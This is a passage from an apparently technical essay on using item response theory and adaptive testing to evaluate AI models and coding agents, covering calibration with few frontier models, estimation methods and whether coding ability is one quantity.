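Since most of the information comes from problems near the respondent's level, an evaluator can save a lot of work by running mainly those. Educational testers call this computerized adaptive testing, and Frederic Lord was writing about its theory in 1968. The procedure is a loop:

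1. Calibrate a bank of problems, which means estimating their difficulties and discriminations from the results of earlier respondents. These values then stay fixed.
2. Give the new respondent a starting ability, usually 0, the middle of the scale.
3. Calculate how much information each unused problem would provide at the current ability estimate, and choose the problem that would provide the most.
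4. Run the respondent on that problem and grade the result.
5. Update the ability estimate using all the results so far.
6. Go back to step 3, and stop when the standard error is small enough or the budget has run out.

Under Rasch's formula, step 3 always picks the problem whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate, so a pass leads to a harder problem and a failure to an easier one. When slopes vary, the rule also favours problems with high discrimination. A prior is almost unavoidable, because after the first problem every respondent has either a perfect score or zero.

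Li and colleagues built an adaptive test for language models called ATLAS, calibrated on more than 3,000 of them. It picks each question at random from the five most informative, to avoid relying too heavily on one type, and asks between 30 and 500 questions in total. With a target standard error of 0.1, it needed an average of 41 questions from a bank of 5,600 drawn from HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole bank by 0.157 on average.

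That is a good result for so few questions, but it is about twice the average error that a standard error of 0.1 would imply. One likely reason is that the algorithm selects questions with high estimated discrimination, which favours those whose estimates are too high by chance. This bias would be worse for a coding benchmark with only a few dozen agents to calibrate on. Errors were also larger for newer AI models. On ARC, a set of science questions, the average error was 0.084 for a random sample of AI models and 0.126 for those released after the ones used in calibration.

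### Fluid Benchmarking

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of whether adaptive selection delays saturation. The researchers used the results of 102 language models to calibrate two-parameter curves for six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness, but not coding. They then followed six other models through training, using 61 to 94 saved versions (checkpoints) of each, for a total of 2,802 combinations of checkpoint and benchmark.

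They compared three ways of scoring the same number of questions. One took a random sample and reported the percentage correct. Another took a random sample and estimated ability. The full method, Fluid Benchmarking, estimated ability from adaptively chosen questions. They judged each on three measures:

- Validity is how closely a language model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another that targets the same skill. A smaller rank distance is better.
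- Variance is how much the score jumps from one checkpoint to the next, relative to the total change over training. Lower is better.
- Saturation is the rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints and their scores. A value near 1 means that the score was still rising as training went on.

| Measure | Method | 10 questions | 50 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
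| Validity (rank distance) | Random, percentage | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| | Random, ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Variance | Random, percentage | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| | Random, ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Saturation (rank correlation) | Random, percentage | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
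| | Random, ability | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Fluid Benchmarking's gain in validity came mostly from estimating ability, and its reduction in noise mostly from choosing the questions. With 500 random questions, ability estimates were slightly noisier than percentages. Fluid Benchmarking halved the noise. It also rarely picked faulty questions, since these tend to have low discrimination. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

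Fifty adaptively chosen questions even beat percentage scores on the complete benchmarks, which had a rank distance of 9.1, a variance of 23.8 and a saturation correlation of 0.85. The variance figure is suspicious, because 500 random questions had a variance of only 10.2, and a full benchmark should not be noisier than a sample from it. The measure divides by the change between the first and last checkpoints, so it probably becomes very large when a language model hardly improves on a benchmark. I would put more weight on the other two measures, on which the fifty questions have only a small advantage over the full benchmarks.

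The saturation result is clearest on HellaSwag. During the last 30% of training, the percentage score of the open language model OLMo2-7B fluctuated around the same level, while its estimated ability kept rising. Over the whole training run, the correlation between checkpoint order and score was 0.91 for randomly chosen questions and 0.99 for adaptively chosen ones.

This saturation is weaker than SWE-bench Verified's. OLMo2-7B had stopped improving on typical HellaSwag questions, but the bank still contained harder questions it had not mastered, and the algorithm selected them. The experiment does not show that adaptive selection would distinguish between AI models that solve nearly everything in the bank.

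### Trials with coding and data agents

For coding agents the main attraction is cost. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, put the average cost of a full SWE-bench Verified run at $350 to $500. They tried adaptive testing with 30 agents whose results they had left out of the calibration, and measured how far each running estimate was from the ability that all the agent's results implied. They compared three strategies:

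- Choose problems at random, starting from a weak prior with a standard deviation of 3 logits.
- Choose the most informative problem each time, starting from the same weak prior.
- Choose the most informative problem each time, starting from a prior based on the agent's parts. The researchers had estimated an ability for each language model and each scaffold from other agents' results, and they centred the prior on the sum of the two.

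With the informed prior, the average error was 0.79 logits before the agent had attempted any problems. Random selection needed about 10 problems to get that close. The three strategies had converged by about 40 problems.

Forty problems are 8% of the benchmark, so if cost scales with the number of problems, running them costs $28 to $40 and gives a rough estimate of an agent's ability. Even if the difficulty of all 40 problems perfectly matched the agent's ability, the standard error under Rasch's formula would be 0.32 logits, and two agents would have to differ by about 0.9 logits for a 95% test to distinguish them.

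The quick convergence also suggests that many problems were close enough to these agents' level to be informative even when chosen at random. An agent that solves 97% of the benchmark would fail about one of 40 random problems, so adaptive selection should have a larger and longer-lasting advantage for such an agent. Evaluators would most want the informed prior for a newly released AI model, but it would be unavailable because the model has no earlier results under any scaffold.

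She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, found that adaptive selection can do worse than random selection. They studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users, whose developers repeatedly run a 519-question benchmark that takes about three hours. They calibrated the questions on 287 runs and tried to predict the full scores of 287 later runs. With 50 questions, adaptive selection under Rasch's formula missed the full score by 6.46 percentage points on average, while random selection missed it by 4.41. The two methods did equally well with 100 questions, and adaptive selection did better with 200, missing by 1.37 points compared with 1.79.

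Adaptive selection under Rasch's formula picks questions of similar difficulty and uses a single ability to predict the agent's results on the rest. If the agent has uneven skills, those questions may be unrepresentative. A version that models several abilities did much better, with an error of 1.97 points with 100 questions and 1.03 with 200.

The team nevertheless adopted a simpler method. They sorted the questions by estimated difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took one question from the middle of each. This fixed set had an error of 2.65 points with 100 questions and 1.40 with 200. Developers could run the questions in parallel and compare results on the same questions across versions of the agent.

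Running problems in parallel is even more valuable when the coding problems are long. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours per problem, so 40 problems chosen one after another could take 320 hours, or about 13 days. They would take at most eight hours if they all ran in parallel. Choosing problems in batches would be a reasonable compromise.

### The limit set by the bank

An adaptive test uses only some of the problems in a bank, and no result has negative information, so under the same response model the test can't give more information than running every problem would. In the earlier example with a hundred easy problems and ten matched ones, an adaptive test would start with the matched ones and reach a standard error of 0.63. Adding the hundred easy problems would lower it to 0.48, and no order of problems could lower it further. Fluid Benchmarking could beat full-benchmark percentages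 because percentages give every question equal weight, including the mislabelled ones.

A saturated bank has too few problems whose difficulty matches the ability of the models being compared. If the 0.44-logit gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra is real, confirming it with one run per problem would take about 1,100 problems like those in SWE-bench Verified, or about 160 matched to the two models' ability. The benchmark probably contains far fewer than 160 such problems, since Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500.

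Terminal-Bench 4.0 has too few problems to separate the leading agents. Even if the difficulty of all 66 problems were perfectly matched to those agents, two agents with one run per problem would have to score about 17 percentage points apart for a 95% test to distinguish them, and the top five are within seven points of each other. Adaptive selection could save some runs, but the benchmark has no spare informative problems to add.

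An AI model stronger than all those used for calibration would also be given problems that none of them had solved. Hofmann and colleagues point out that these problems all get the same maximum difficulty, so the algorithm reaches them quickly and then can't rank them by difficulty.

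## Whether a handful of frontier models is enough to calibrate a problem

Li and colleagues calibrated their bank on more than 3,000 language models, and Hofmann and colleagues on 102. On a new and very hard coding benchmark, perhaps only about five frontier models can solve any of the harder problems.

### What five results tell about one problem

Suppose five frontier models each attempt a new problem once, and we already know their abilities exactly. In Rasch's formula, the probability of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so each result gives as much information about the problem's difficulty as about the model's ability. That is at most 0.25 units per result, or 1.25 units for all five, so the standard error of the difficulty estimate is at least 1/√1.25 ≈ 0.89 logits.

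A 95% interval then extends about 1.75 logits in each direction. If a model's ability equals the estimated difficulty, its true chance of solving the problem could be anywhere from 15% to 85%.

The estimate is also coarse. If the five models are equally able, only the number of passes matters, and there are just six possibilities.

| Models that solve the problem | Estimated difficulty, relative to the models' ability |
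|---|---|
| 0 | no finite estimate |
| 1 | 1.39 above |
| 2 | 0.41 above |
| 3 | 0.41 below |
| 4 | 1.39 below |
| 5 | no finite estimate |

One lucky patch can move the difficulty by almost a full logit.

Steep problems are easier to locate. Under the two-parameter formula, the information about difficulty is a²P(1 − P), so with a discrimination of 2 the smallest possible error falls to 0.45. But this assumes that we know the discrimination, and five similar models reveal very little about it. Their information about the slope is

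I(a) = Σ (θ − b)² P(1 − P)

A model whose ability equals the problem's difficulty gives the most information about the difficulty but none about the slope, because its chance of success is 50% whatever the slope is. If all five models are within half a logit of the difficulty and the slope is near 1, each contributes at most 0.5² × 0.235 ≈ 0.059 to the information about the slope. The total is at most 0.29, so the standard error of the slope is at least 1.8, which is too large to tell a slope of 1 from a slope of 0 or 4.

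Results from five models often give no usable estimate for a problem. Suppose the models have abilities of −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and the problem has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The five passes or failures can form 32 patterns, and adding up the probabilities of the patterns that lead to each kind of estimate gives the chance of getting it.

| Estimated slope | Chance |
|---|---|
| Positive and finite | 32% |
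| Infinite, because every model that passes is stronger than every model that fails | 22% |
| Zero | 17% |
| Negative, because the stronger models seem to do worse | 23% |
| None, because all five pass or all five fail | 6% |

The true slope is perfectly ordinary, yet the estimate is positive and finite only about a third of the time.

### Problems that every model fails or solves

A problem that every model fails has no finite difficulty estimate, for the same reason that a model with a perfect score has no finite ability estimate. The results only set a lower limit on the problem's difficulty. If five models had equal ability and the problem were less than 0.2 logits above it, the chance of all five failing would be less than 5%.

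As with perfect scores, the choice of prior then determines the estimate. With a bell-shaped prior centred on the models' ability, the most likely difficulty is 1.2 logits above that ability if the prior's standard deviation is 1, and 2.7 logits if it is 3.

Results on SWE-bench Verified show that one model can solve a problem even when many others have failed it. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard, each consisting of one agent's results on all 500 problems. The agents date from October 2023 to September 2026, and the best of them solved 79.2%. All 166 runs failed the same 27 problems, which Bulut left out when fitting the two-parameter formula. In Vals AI's test, however, Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 problems, so it must have solved at least 12 of those 27, though it may have seen some of the solutions in training.

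Problems that every model solves also have no finite difficulty estimate. The five leaders in Vals AI's test each failed between 15 and 23 of the 500 problems, so they failed at most 107 different ones. At least 393 problems would therefore have no finite difficulty estimate from these five models' results alone. Bulut's table has no problems that every agent solved, because it includes agents that solved almost nothing.

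### How programs fit abilities and difficulties together

So far we have taken the models' abilities as known, but a program normally has to estimate them together with the difficulties. The most direct method, joint maximum likelihood, is to search for the abilities and difficulties that make the table of results most likely.

This method is well known to be statistically inconsistent. Truong and Koyejo explain that if the number of problems stays fixed, the estimated difficulties do not converge to the true ones no matter how many respondents take the test, because each respondent adds another unknown ability to estimate. They consider the bias small for AI benchmarks, most of which have more than 100 questions.

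That reassurance applies to the difficulties. When a few models attempt many problems, the same bias affects the abilities, because Rasch's formula treats ability and difficulty symmetrically. Suppose Model A solves 30 problems that Model B fails, and Model B solves 10 that Model A fails. Joint estimation sets the difficulty of each of these 40 problems halfway between the two models' abilities. A solves 75% of them, so its estimated ability is 1.10 logits above their difficulty and 2.20 logits above B's ability.

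Under Rasch's formula, when exactly one of two models solves a problem, the odds that it was model A depend only on the difference in ability between the models, not on the problem's difficulty. If A is the solver in three of every four such cases, the odds are 3 to 1 and the ability gap is about ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Estimating abilities and difficulties jointly doubles that gap to about 2.20, and adding more problems doesn't correct the error. With five models, joint estimation exaggerates gaps by roughly a quarter.

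The calculation that gave 1.10 is an example of conditional maximum likelihood, which removes one set of unknowns by using only comparisons that don't depend on it. In human testing, psychometricians remove the abilities by conditioning on each person's total score, which gives consistent difficulty estimates. The method works only for Rasch's formula, because under the other formulas the total score doesn't contain all the information about ability.

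Marginal maximum likelihood works for every response model. It assumes that abilities follow some distribution, usually a bell curve, and averages the likelihood over it. The standard procedure, called expectation-maximization, alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current difficulties to work out how plausible each possible ability is for each respondent.
2. Adjust each problem's difficulty until the expected number of passes equals the observed number.

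The estimated difficulties converge to the true values as the number of respondents grows, provided that the assumed distribution is right. Five respondents are too few to check that distribution's shape.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from priors on all the parameters and draws thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the results. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain the estimates are. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Latency-Response Theory Model* that MCMC is slow for large benchmarks, because every step redraws all the abilities and problem parameters.

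Calibration also needs checks. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses MCMC to fit Rasch's formula and monitors whether separate chains of draws agree and whether they contain enough effectively independent draws. It also checks the response matrix by ranking models by success rate and problems by how often models solve them, then measuring how far the results depart from the pattern that a single ability and equal slopes would produce. Checking the response matrix matters more when there are few models, because the chains can agree perfectly on a difficulty that comes almost entirely from the prior.

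Variational inference is faster than MCMC. It gives each parameter a simple distribution, usually a bell curve, and adjusts these distributions to approximate the result MCMC would reach. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) applies it to about 415,000 results from coding agents, on the grounds that joint maximum likelihood is fragile when some agents or problems have far fewer results than others. The usual weakness of variational inference is that it understates uncertainty, because fitting a separate distribution to each parameter ignores the correlation between errors in ability and errors in difficulty.

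The newest option is a neural estimator. *Lost in Benchmarks?* uses one network to estimate each model's ability from the model's identity, and another to estimate the problem parameters of the four-parameter formula from each problem's identity. It trains both networks until the formula predicts the results well. The problem network receives an arbitrary label for each problem but not its text, so its only evidence about a problem is the same passes and failures that the other methods use.

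### How many respondents human testers ask for

Psychometricians have long had rules of thumb for this. John Michael Linacre's, from 1994, covers Rasch's formula and asks for about 30 people to place a difficulty within one logit with 95% confidence, and about 100 to place it within half a logit. The formula for information gives similar numbers:

| Respondents | Difficulty, clustered | Slope, clustered | Difficulty, spread out | Slope, spread out |
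|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 | 1.84 | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| 30 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The entries are standard errors for a problem with a slope of 1, assuming we know the respondents' abilities. Clustered respondents are split evenly between 0.5 logits above the problem's difficulty and 0.5 logits below it. Spread-out respondents are normally distributed around the difficulty, with a standard deviation of 1 logit. Both groups give about equally precise estimates of the difficulty, but the clustered group needs about two and a half times as many respondents to estimate the slope as precisely as the spread-out group.

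Frederic Lord argued in a 1983 chapter, *Small N Justifies Rasch Model*, that with few respondents, errors in the estimated slopes can do more damage than wrongly assuming that all slopes are equal.

Studies of more complex response models use or recommend far more people. *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026) extends the two-parameter formula to use response times and tests its calibration on simulated groups of 500 and 1,000 people, treating 500 as a demanding but realistic lower level. For the three-parameter formula, *How Well Does Monte Carlo Simulation Perform in Generating Datasets* finds that recovering the parameters accurately takes more than 1,000 people, preferably 2,000, and a test of at least 40 questions.

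These numbers are for distinct respondents. Running the same five models again makes each model's success rate more precise but adds no new respondents, as Takayama and Shimizu stress. In their simulations with 25 to 1,000 respondents, once there were about 100, errors in the problem parameters shrank with the square root of the number of respondents, so an evaluator needs four times as many models to halve the error.

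Takayama and Shimizu get more information from each respondent on multiple-choice tests by using the probability it assigns to the correct option, which many language models can report, instead of only a pass or a failure. In their simulations, adding 50 respondents with these probabilities to 100 ordinary ones improved calibration slightly more than adding another 100 ordinary ones. Coding agents offer no comparable probability because they write patches instead of choosing from listed options.

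### Simulations with realistic sets of AI models

The rules for human testing assume large groups with roughly bell-shaped abilities. AI benchmarks have fewer respondents, many more problems, and abilities that may be skewed or clustered. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined the effects of these conditions in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They used problem parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks to generate artificial response matrices under three common response models. Because they had set the true values, they could measure how well each fitting method recovered them.

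A simulation study compared marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and the type of neural estimator used in *Lost in Benchmarks?* across 18,000 conditions. It tested whether each method could finish and how reliably it ranked models, predicted scores and described problems. Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that did scale could give unreliable rankings and problem parameters when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

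Computing time should rarely be an obstacle for a hard coding benchmark. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 problems, and Bulut fitted mixed versions of the Rasch model to all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified in a few minutes. The shortage of models is harder to overcome. Bulut cites simulations by Jiang and colleagues as showing that data from 30 respondents give poor estimates of problem parameters.

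Jiang and colleagues recommend a check that any evaluator can run:

1. Fit the response model to the real results.
2. Treat the fitted abilities and problem parameters as the truth, and use them to generate artificial tables of the same size.
3. Fit the response model to each artificial table.
4. Compare the new estimates with the values that generated the table.

If the estimates are badly wrong under these ideal conditions, where the response model is correct by construction, estimates from real data deserve little trust.

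Bulut's own simulations seem more encouraging at first. Each simulated leaderboard has 15 models and six scaffolds and includes 30% or 60% of the possible combinations, which gives about 27 or 54 agents. Across 160 such leaderboards, the estimated difficulties correlated with the true ones at 0.96 on average.

But the true difficulties were widely spread, with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, so a correlation of 0.96 still leaves a typical error of about 0.4 logits, close to the figure for 30 respondents in the table above. Estimates this accurate can separate easy problems from hard ones, but they could easily put two problems half a logit apart in the wrong order. The simulations also gave all problems the same slope and drew the abilities from bell curves, so they avoided the conditions that Jiang and colleagues found most troublesome.

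When models cluster by ability, it is hard to calibrate a problem whose difficulty falls in the gap between clusters. Suppose six older models have an ability of −2, six frontier models have an ability of 2, and a problem lies halfway between them with a slope of 2. Each frontier model has a 98% chance of solving it, and each older model has a 2% chance. There is about an 80% chance that all six frontier models pass and all six older ones fail. Those results fit almost any difficulty within the four-logit gap, and their likelihood keeps rising as the slope gets steeper. A slope of 2 is not unusual, since Bulut found a median slope of 2.3 on SWE-bench Verified, on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of about 1.

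These errors matter less when an ability estimate draws on many problems, because errors in the problems' difficulties partly cancel out. Bulut calibrated SWE-bench Verified on about four fifths of the 166 runs and gave each remaining agent an adaptive test of 25 problems. The full scores predicted from those tests were off by 3.2 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to place an agent on a leaderboard that runs from 0.4% to 79.2%, but not to separate Vals AI's top five, which were only 1.6 points apart. Averaging also doesn't reduce the error in decisions about a single problem, such as whether it is hard enough to keep.

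### Twelve models and 41,871 problems

*Lost in Benchmarks?* is the most ambitious attempt to calibrate problems with few models. It uses 12 models to calibrate 41,871 problems from 11 benchmarks, including the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. Eight of the models were strong at the time, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5. The researchers also included four weak models, such as Vicuna-7B, because they worried that strong models would solve most of the problems.

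Each problem has four parameters to estimate from 12 results. Twelve passes or failures can form only 4,096 patterns, and there are ten times as many problems as patterns. Two problems with the same pattern have the same likelihood. If the neural estimator gives them different difficulties, the difference must come from its random starting values or the course of its training.

The study's stability test suggests that such differences are large. The researchers retrained the estimator on random subsets of the problems and compared the new parameters with the originals. Each problem in a subset kept all 12 of its results, so its parameters should hardly change apart from a shift in the scale. The correlation for difficulty was 0.90 with 30% of the problems, 0.74 with 50% and 0.95 with 70%. That is a lot of variation for estimates based on unchanged results, although the researchers call it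 stable.

The neural estimator predicted held-out results better than the same four-parameter formula fitted by maximum likelihood, with 80.0% correct against 72.1%. Its advantage in ranking models is much smaller. The researchers ranked the 12 models separately on two halves of the test data. The neural estimator gave the same ranking on both halves, while maximum likelihood and MCMC each had a rank correlation of 0.97 between the halves, which means that one pair of models out of 66 changed places.

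The study concludes that existing benchmarks are too easy for the best models, since the highest problem difficulties rarely exceed 1.0 while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 have abilities well above 3.0. It also measures how steep each problem's curve is at the best model's ability, and finds that most benchmarks leave little room to measure further improvement. On this measure, HumanEval ranks ninth of the 11 benchmarks and MBPP fourth.

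The broad conclusion is plausible for benchmarks such as HellaSwag and ARC, and ordinary percentages would support it without a response model. The gap between 1.0 and 3.0 is much less certain. When all the strong models fail a problem, the four-parameter formula can fit that result with either a high difficulty or a low upper limit on the chance of success, and 12 results aren't enough to distinguish the two. TheoremQA, a set of university-level science questions, ranks as the hardest benchmark in the study and also has the lowest upper limits. The benchmarks ranked second and third for difficulty are ninth and tenth for upper limits. Some of the missing difficulty may have been absorbed by the upper limit parameter.

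The simulations by Jiang and colleagues are another reason for caution. They included this type of estimator, and problem parameters were unreliable when estimated from small sets of models. Results were already poor with 30 models, and here there are only 12, which fall into a strong group and a weak one.

*Lost in Benchmarks?* reports a more promising result for whole sets of problems. When strong models were ranked on the 1,000 problems with the most Fisher information, the rank correlation with a ranking based on human preferences was 0.90, against 0.24 for all 41,871 problems. These values are consistent with a comparison of seven models, in which the selected problems would put 20 of the 21 pairs in the same order as human judges, and the full set 13. Seven models are few, but the comparison uses outside evidence, and the selection may work even if many individual parameters are wrong.

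### Whether older and weaker models can fill the gap

An obvious way to make up for the shortage of frontier models is to add older and smaller ones. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard has 166 runs because it goes back three years, and the formulas don't require respondents to be recent.

Weaker models help calibrate problems that frontier models solve about half the time. An older model three logits below such a problem has a 5% chance of solving it. Its result gives 0.045 units of information about the difficulty, so it takes five or six such models to match one frontier model. The same older model gives 0.41 units of information about the slope, seven times as much as a frontier model half a logit from the difficulty.

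Calibrating a problem with both old and new models works only if one smooth curve describes both groups. Otherwise, the slope estimated from them together may be a poor guide to how well the problem separates two new models. *Lost in Benchmarks?* selected the 400 problems with the highest estimated discrimination. With weak models included, the variance of the scores was 0.184 on these problems, compared with 0.043 on the full set. Without the weak models, the variance on the selected problems was zero to four decimal places, so they could not separate the strong models from each other.

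If most of the models used to fit the slopes are old, the problems with the most weight may be ones that all the leading models solve, and those problems can't break ties between the leaders.

Older models add almost no information about the difficulty of a problem that every frontier model fails. In the earlier case, five failures and a prior with a standard deviation of 3 logits gave an estimated difficulty of 2.7 logits above the frontier models. Adding 20 models that are 3 logits weaker and also fail raises the estimate only to 2.9, because we already expected the weaker models to fail.

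Even thousands of weak respondents may not calibrate a hard problem. Takayama and Shimizu combined results from about 6,500 language models, nearly all from a leaderboard of open models, on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. The estimated slope was zero for 58 of 100 college mathematics questions and 121 of 270 high school mathematics questions, but for only five of 193 questions in high school government and politics. A slope near zero also makes the difficulty estimate unstable, because the calculation divides by the slope. Some of the zero-slope questions may be faulty, but many were probably too hard for most of the models. Among the high school mathematics questions with a positive slope, the median difficulty was 2.3 standard deviations above the average model.

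## Whether coding ability is one stable quantity

Researchers often call an agent's ability a latent trait, meaning a stable quantity that underlies its results. This description combines three of the assumptions behind the response models: that one number is enough to describe ability, that this number stays the same during the test, and that a problem is equally hard for all agents of the same ability. Any of the three can be false while the others are true.

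### Response models with several abilities

A multidimensional response model gives each respondent several abilities and each problem a weight for each ability. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) calls a problem's list of weights its loading vector. With two abilities, the formula is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)))

where d sets how hard the problem is overall. Suppose a problem requires both web development and database work, with both weights equal to 1 and d equal to 0. An agent with abilities of 2 and −2 then has a 50% chance of solving it, the same as an agent with 0 and 0. Psychometricians call this formula compensatory, because strength in one skill makes up for weakness in the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person, which we can do by face or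 by voice.

In many coding problems, strength in one skill probably can't make up for weakness in another. If a patch has to pass every test, a broken database query will sink it however good the web code is. A non-compensatory formula might multiply the chances of getting each part right, which would give the balanced agent a 25% chance of success and the lopsided one about 10%.

One way to find out how many abilities a table of results supports is parallel analysis:

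1. Find the weighted sums of scores, called components, that account for most of the variation between models.
2. Do the same for random tables of the same shape.
3. Keep only the components that are larger than their counterparts in the random tables.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied parallel analysis to the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a larger set of benchmarks. Its first component accounted for about half the variance, and three coding benchmarks (Aider polyglot, SWE-bench Verified and GSO) had weights similar to those of science and mathematics tests. Models scored high on a second, borderline significant component if they did relatively well on computer-use and other agentic tasks and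 relatively poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude.

Another approach is to fit response models with different numbers of abilities, or dimensions, and see which best predicts results left out of the fitting. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, did this for five benchmarks, each with between 1,823 and 5,000 language models. For each benchmark, they chose the simplest response model that predicted about as well as the best one. The chosen models had between 8 and 128 dimensions.

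The findings of one dimension and of 128 differ less than they seem to, because benchmark totals average out the peculiarities of single questions, whereas those peculiarities can help predict single answers. Zheng and Yang use their dimensions only to improve prediction and don't interpret them as skills. Some of the dimensions may reflect groups of near-identical questions or groups of models fine-tuned from the same original.

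*BenchMIRT*, released by the research institute Ai2 in September 2026, also analyzes results question by question. Ai2 fitted a multidimensional response model to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety. Ai2 didn't give the response model any information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared each time the researchers repeated it.

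Some benchmarks measured something other than their stated goal. Scores on BBQ, a social bias test usually grouped with safety benchmarks, depended much more on reasoning. On WMDP, which covers dangerous knowledge, better reasoners scored lower because refusals and failures to answer count as correct. A coding benchmark could instead count a safety refusal as a lack of ability. Terminal-Bench 2.0 includes cryptanalysis, and a model that refused such a problem on safety grounds would get the same zero as one that couldn't solve it.

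None of the benchmarks that Ai2 names tests coding, so BenchMIRT provides no direct evidence on whether coding is one ability. The two dimensions also depend on the choice of benchmarks, and an analysis of ten safety tests and six reasoning tests is unlikely to reveal a separate debugging skill.

Studies of code itself find that some coding skills are not closely related. *COMPASS* (2025) measured the correctness, efficiency and quality of generated code, and found a moderate correlation between correctness and efficiency but almost none between correctness and quality (−0.014). *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that models good at solving problems were usually also good at explaining the solution, but skill at writing test cases was not closely related to either. SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench grade only whether the final result passes the tests, so a single ability estimate fitted to their results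 does not measure code quality.

### One factor across all models, several among the best

A large sample of models can show a strong general factor even if coding ability among the leading models consists of several separate skills. Suppose a model's abilities in web development and system administration each equal its general ability plus a part specific to that skill. General ability and the two specific parts are independent, and each specific part has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits.

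| Models compared | Standard deviation of general ability | Correlation between the two skills | Chance that two models swap places between skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years of releases | 2.0 | 0.94 | 11% |
| Current leaders | 0.3 | 0.26 | 41% |

Specific skills vary by the same amount in both rows. General ability varies so much across three years of releases that it obscures these differences. It varies little among the current leaders, so knowing which of two models is better at web development only weakly predicts which is better at system administration.

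Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. But it notes that some of the benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank similarly on almost any test.

Problems in SWE-bench Verified agree less on how to rank agents when the range of agents is narrower. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard index of internal consistency, which is high when different problems rank agents in the same way. The index was 0.994 for all 134 agents in the data, 0.722 for the top 20 and 0.475 for the top ten. Testers conventionally want about 0.90 for decisions about individuals.

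The consistency index falls when agents are equally strong as well as when their skills differ, so a low value doesn't prove that the top ten have different skills. Other figures in the study suggest that their skills are fairly similar. In a typical pair from the 16 best agents, the stronger agent solved 93.5% of the problems that the weaker one solved. The top ten together solved 449 problems, only 53 more than the best single agent.

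Evaluators can't settle whether coding ability is one stable quantity by running a factor analysis on frontier models alone. The study of 156 models treated a sample of more than 100 as the minimum for a valid analysis, and there are never that many frontier models at once.

Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on many tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the contingent explanation is right, the general factor could weaken whenever developers' priorities diverge, and task difficulties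 estimated from older models would become less reliable.

### What changes the score of an unchanged model

Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* that school exams and AI benchmarks assume ability stays fixed during the test. This may not hold for students, who can learn from one question to the next. The assumption is safer for coding agents because they usually start each problem in a new environment with no memory of the last one, unless the scaffold saves notes between problems. The larger changes in an agent's ability come from how evaluators and developers set up the model.

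The scaffold is the best documented of these influences. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, depending on which of nine scaffolds it ran in. That range is 29.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points across the top 30 of the leaderboard. Results also varied under the same scaffold name. Three submissions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a scaffold by the software company EPAM solved 198, 277 and 314 problems.

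Many models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text they generate while reasoning before they answer. For its component analysis, Epoch AI kept only each model's best score across its effort settings. This is sensible for measuring a model's best performance, but a company that runs the model at low effort to save money will get weaker performance.

A token budget, which limits how much text a run can use, affects the relative difficulty of problems as well as overall performance. A limit that hardly affects a quick bug fix will cut off many runs on a problem that takes hours. Calibration then overestimates the long problem's difficulty. If the evaluator later raises the limit, long problems become easier relative to short ones, and the old difficulty estimates no longer apply.

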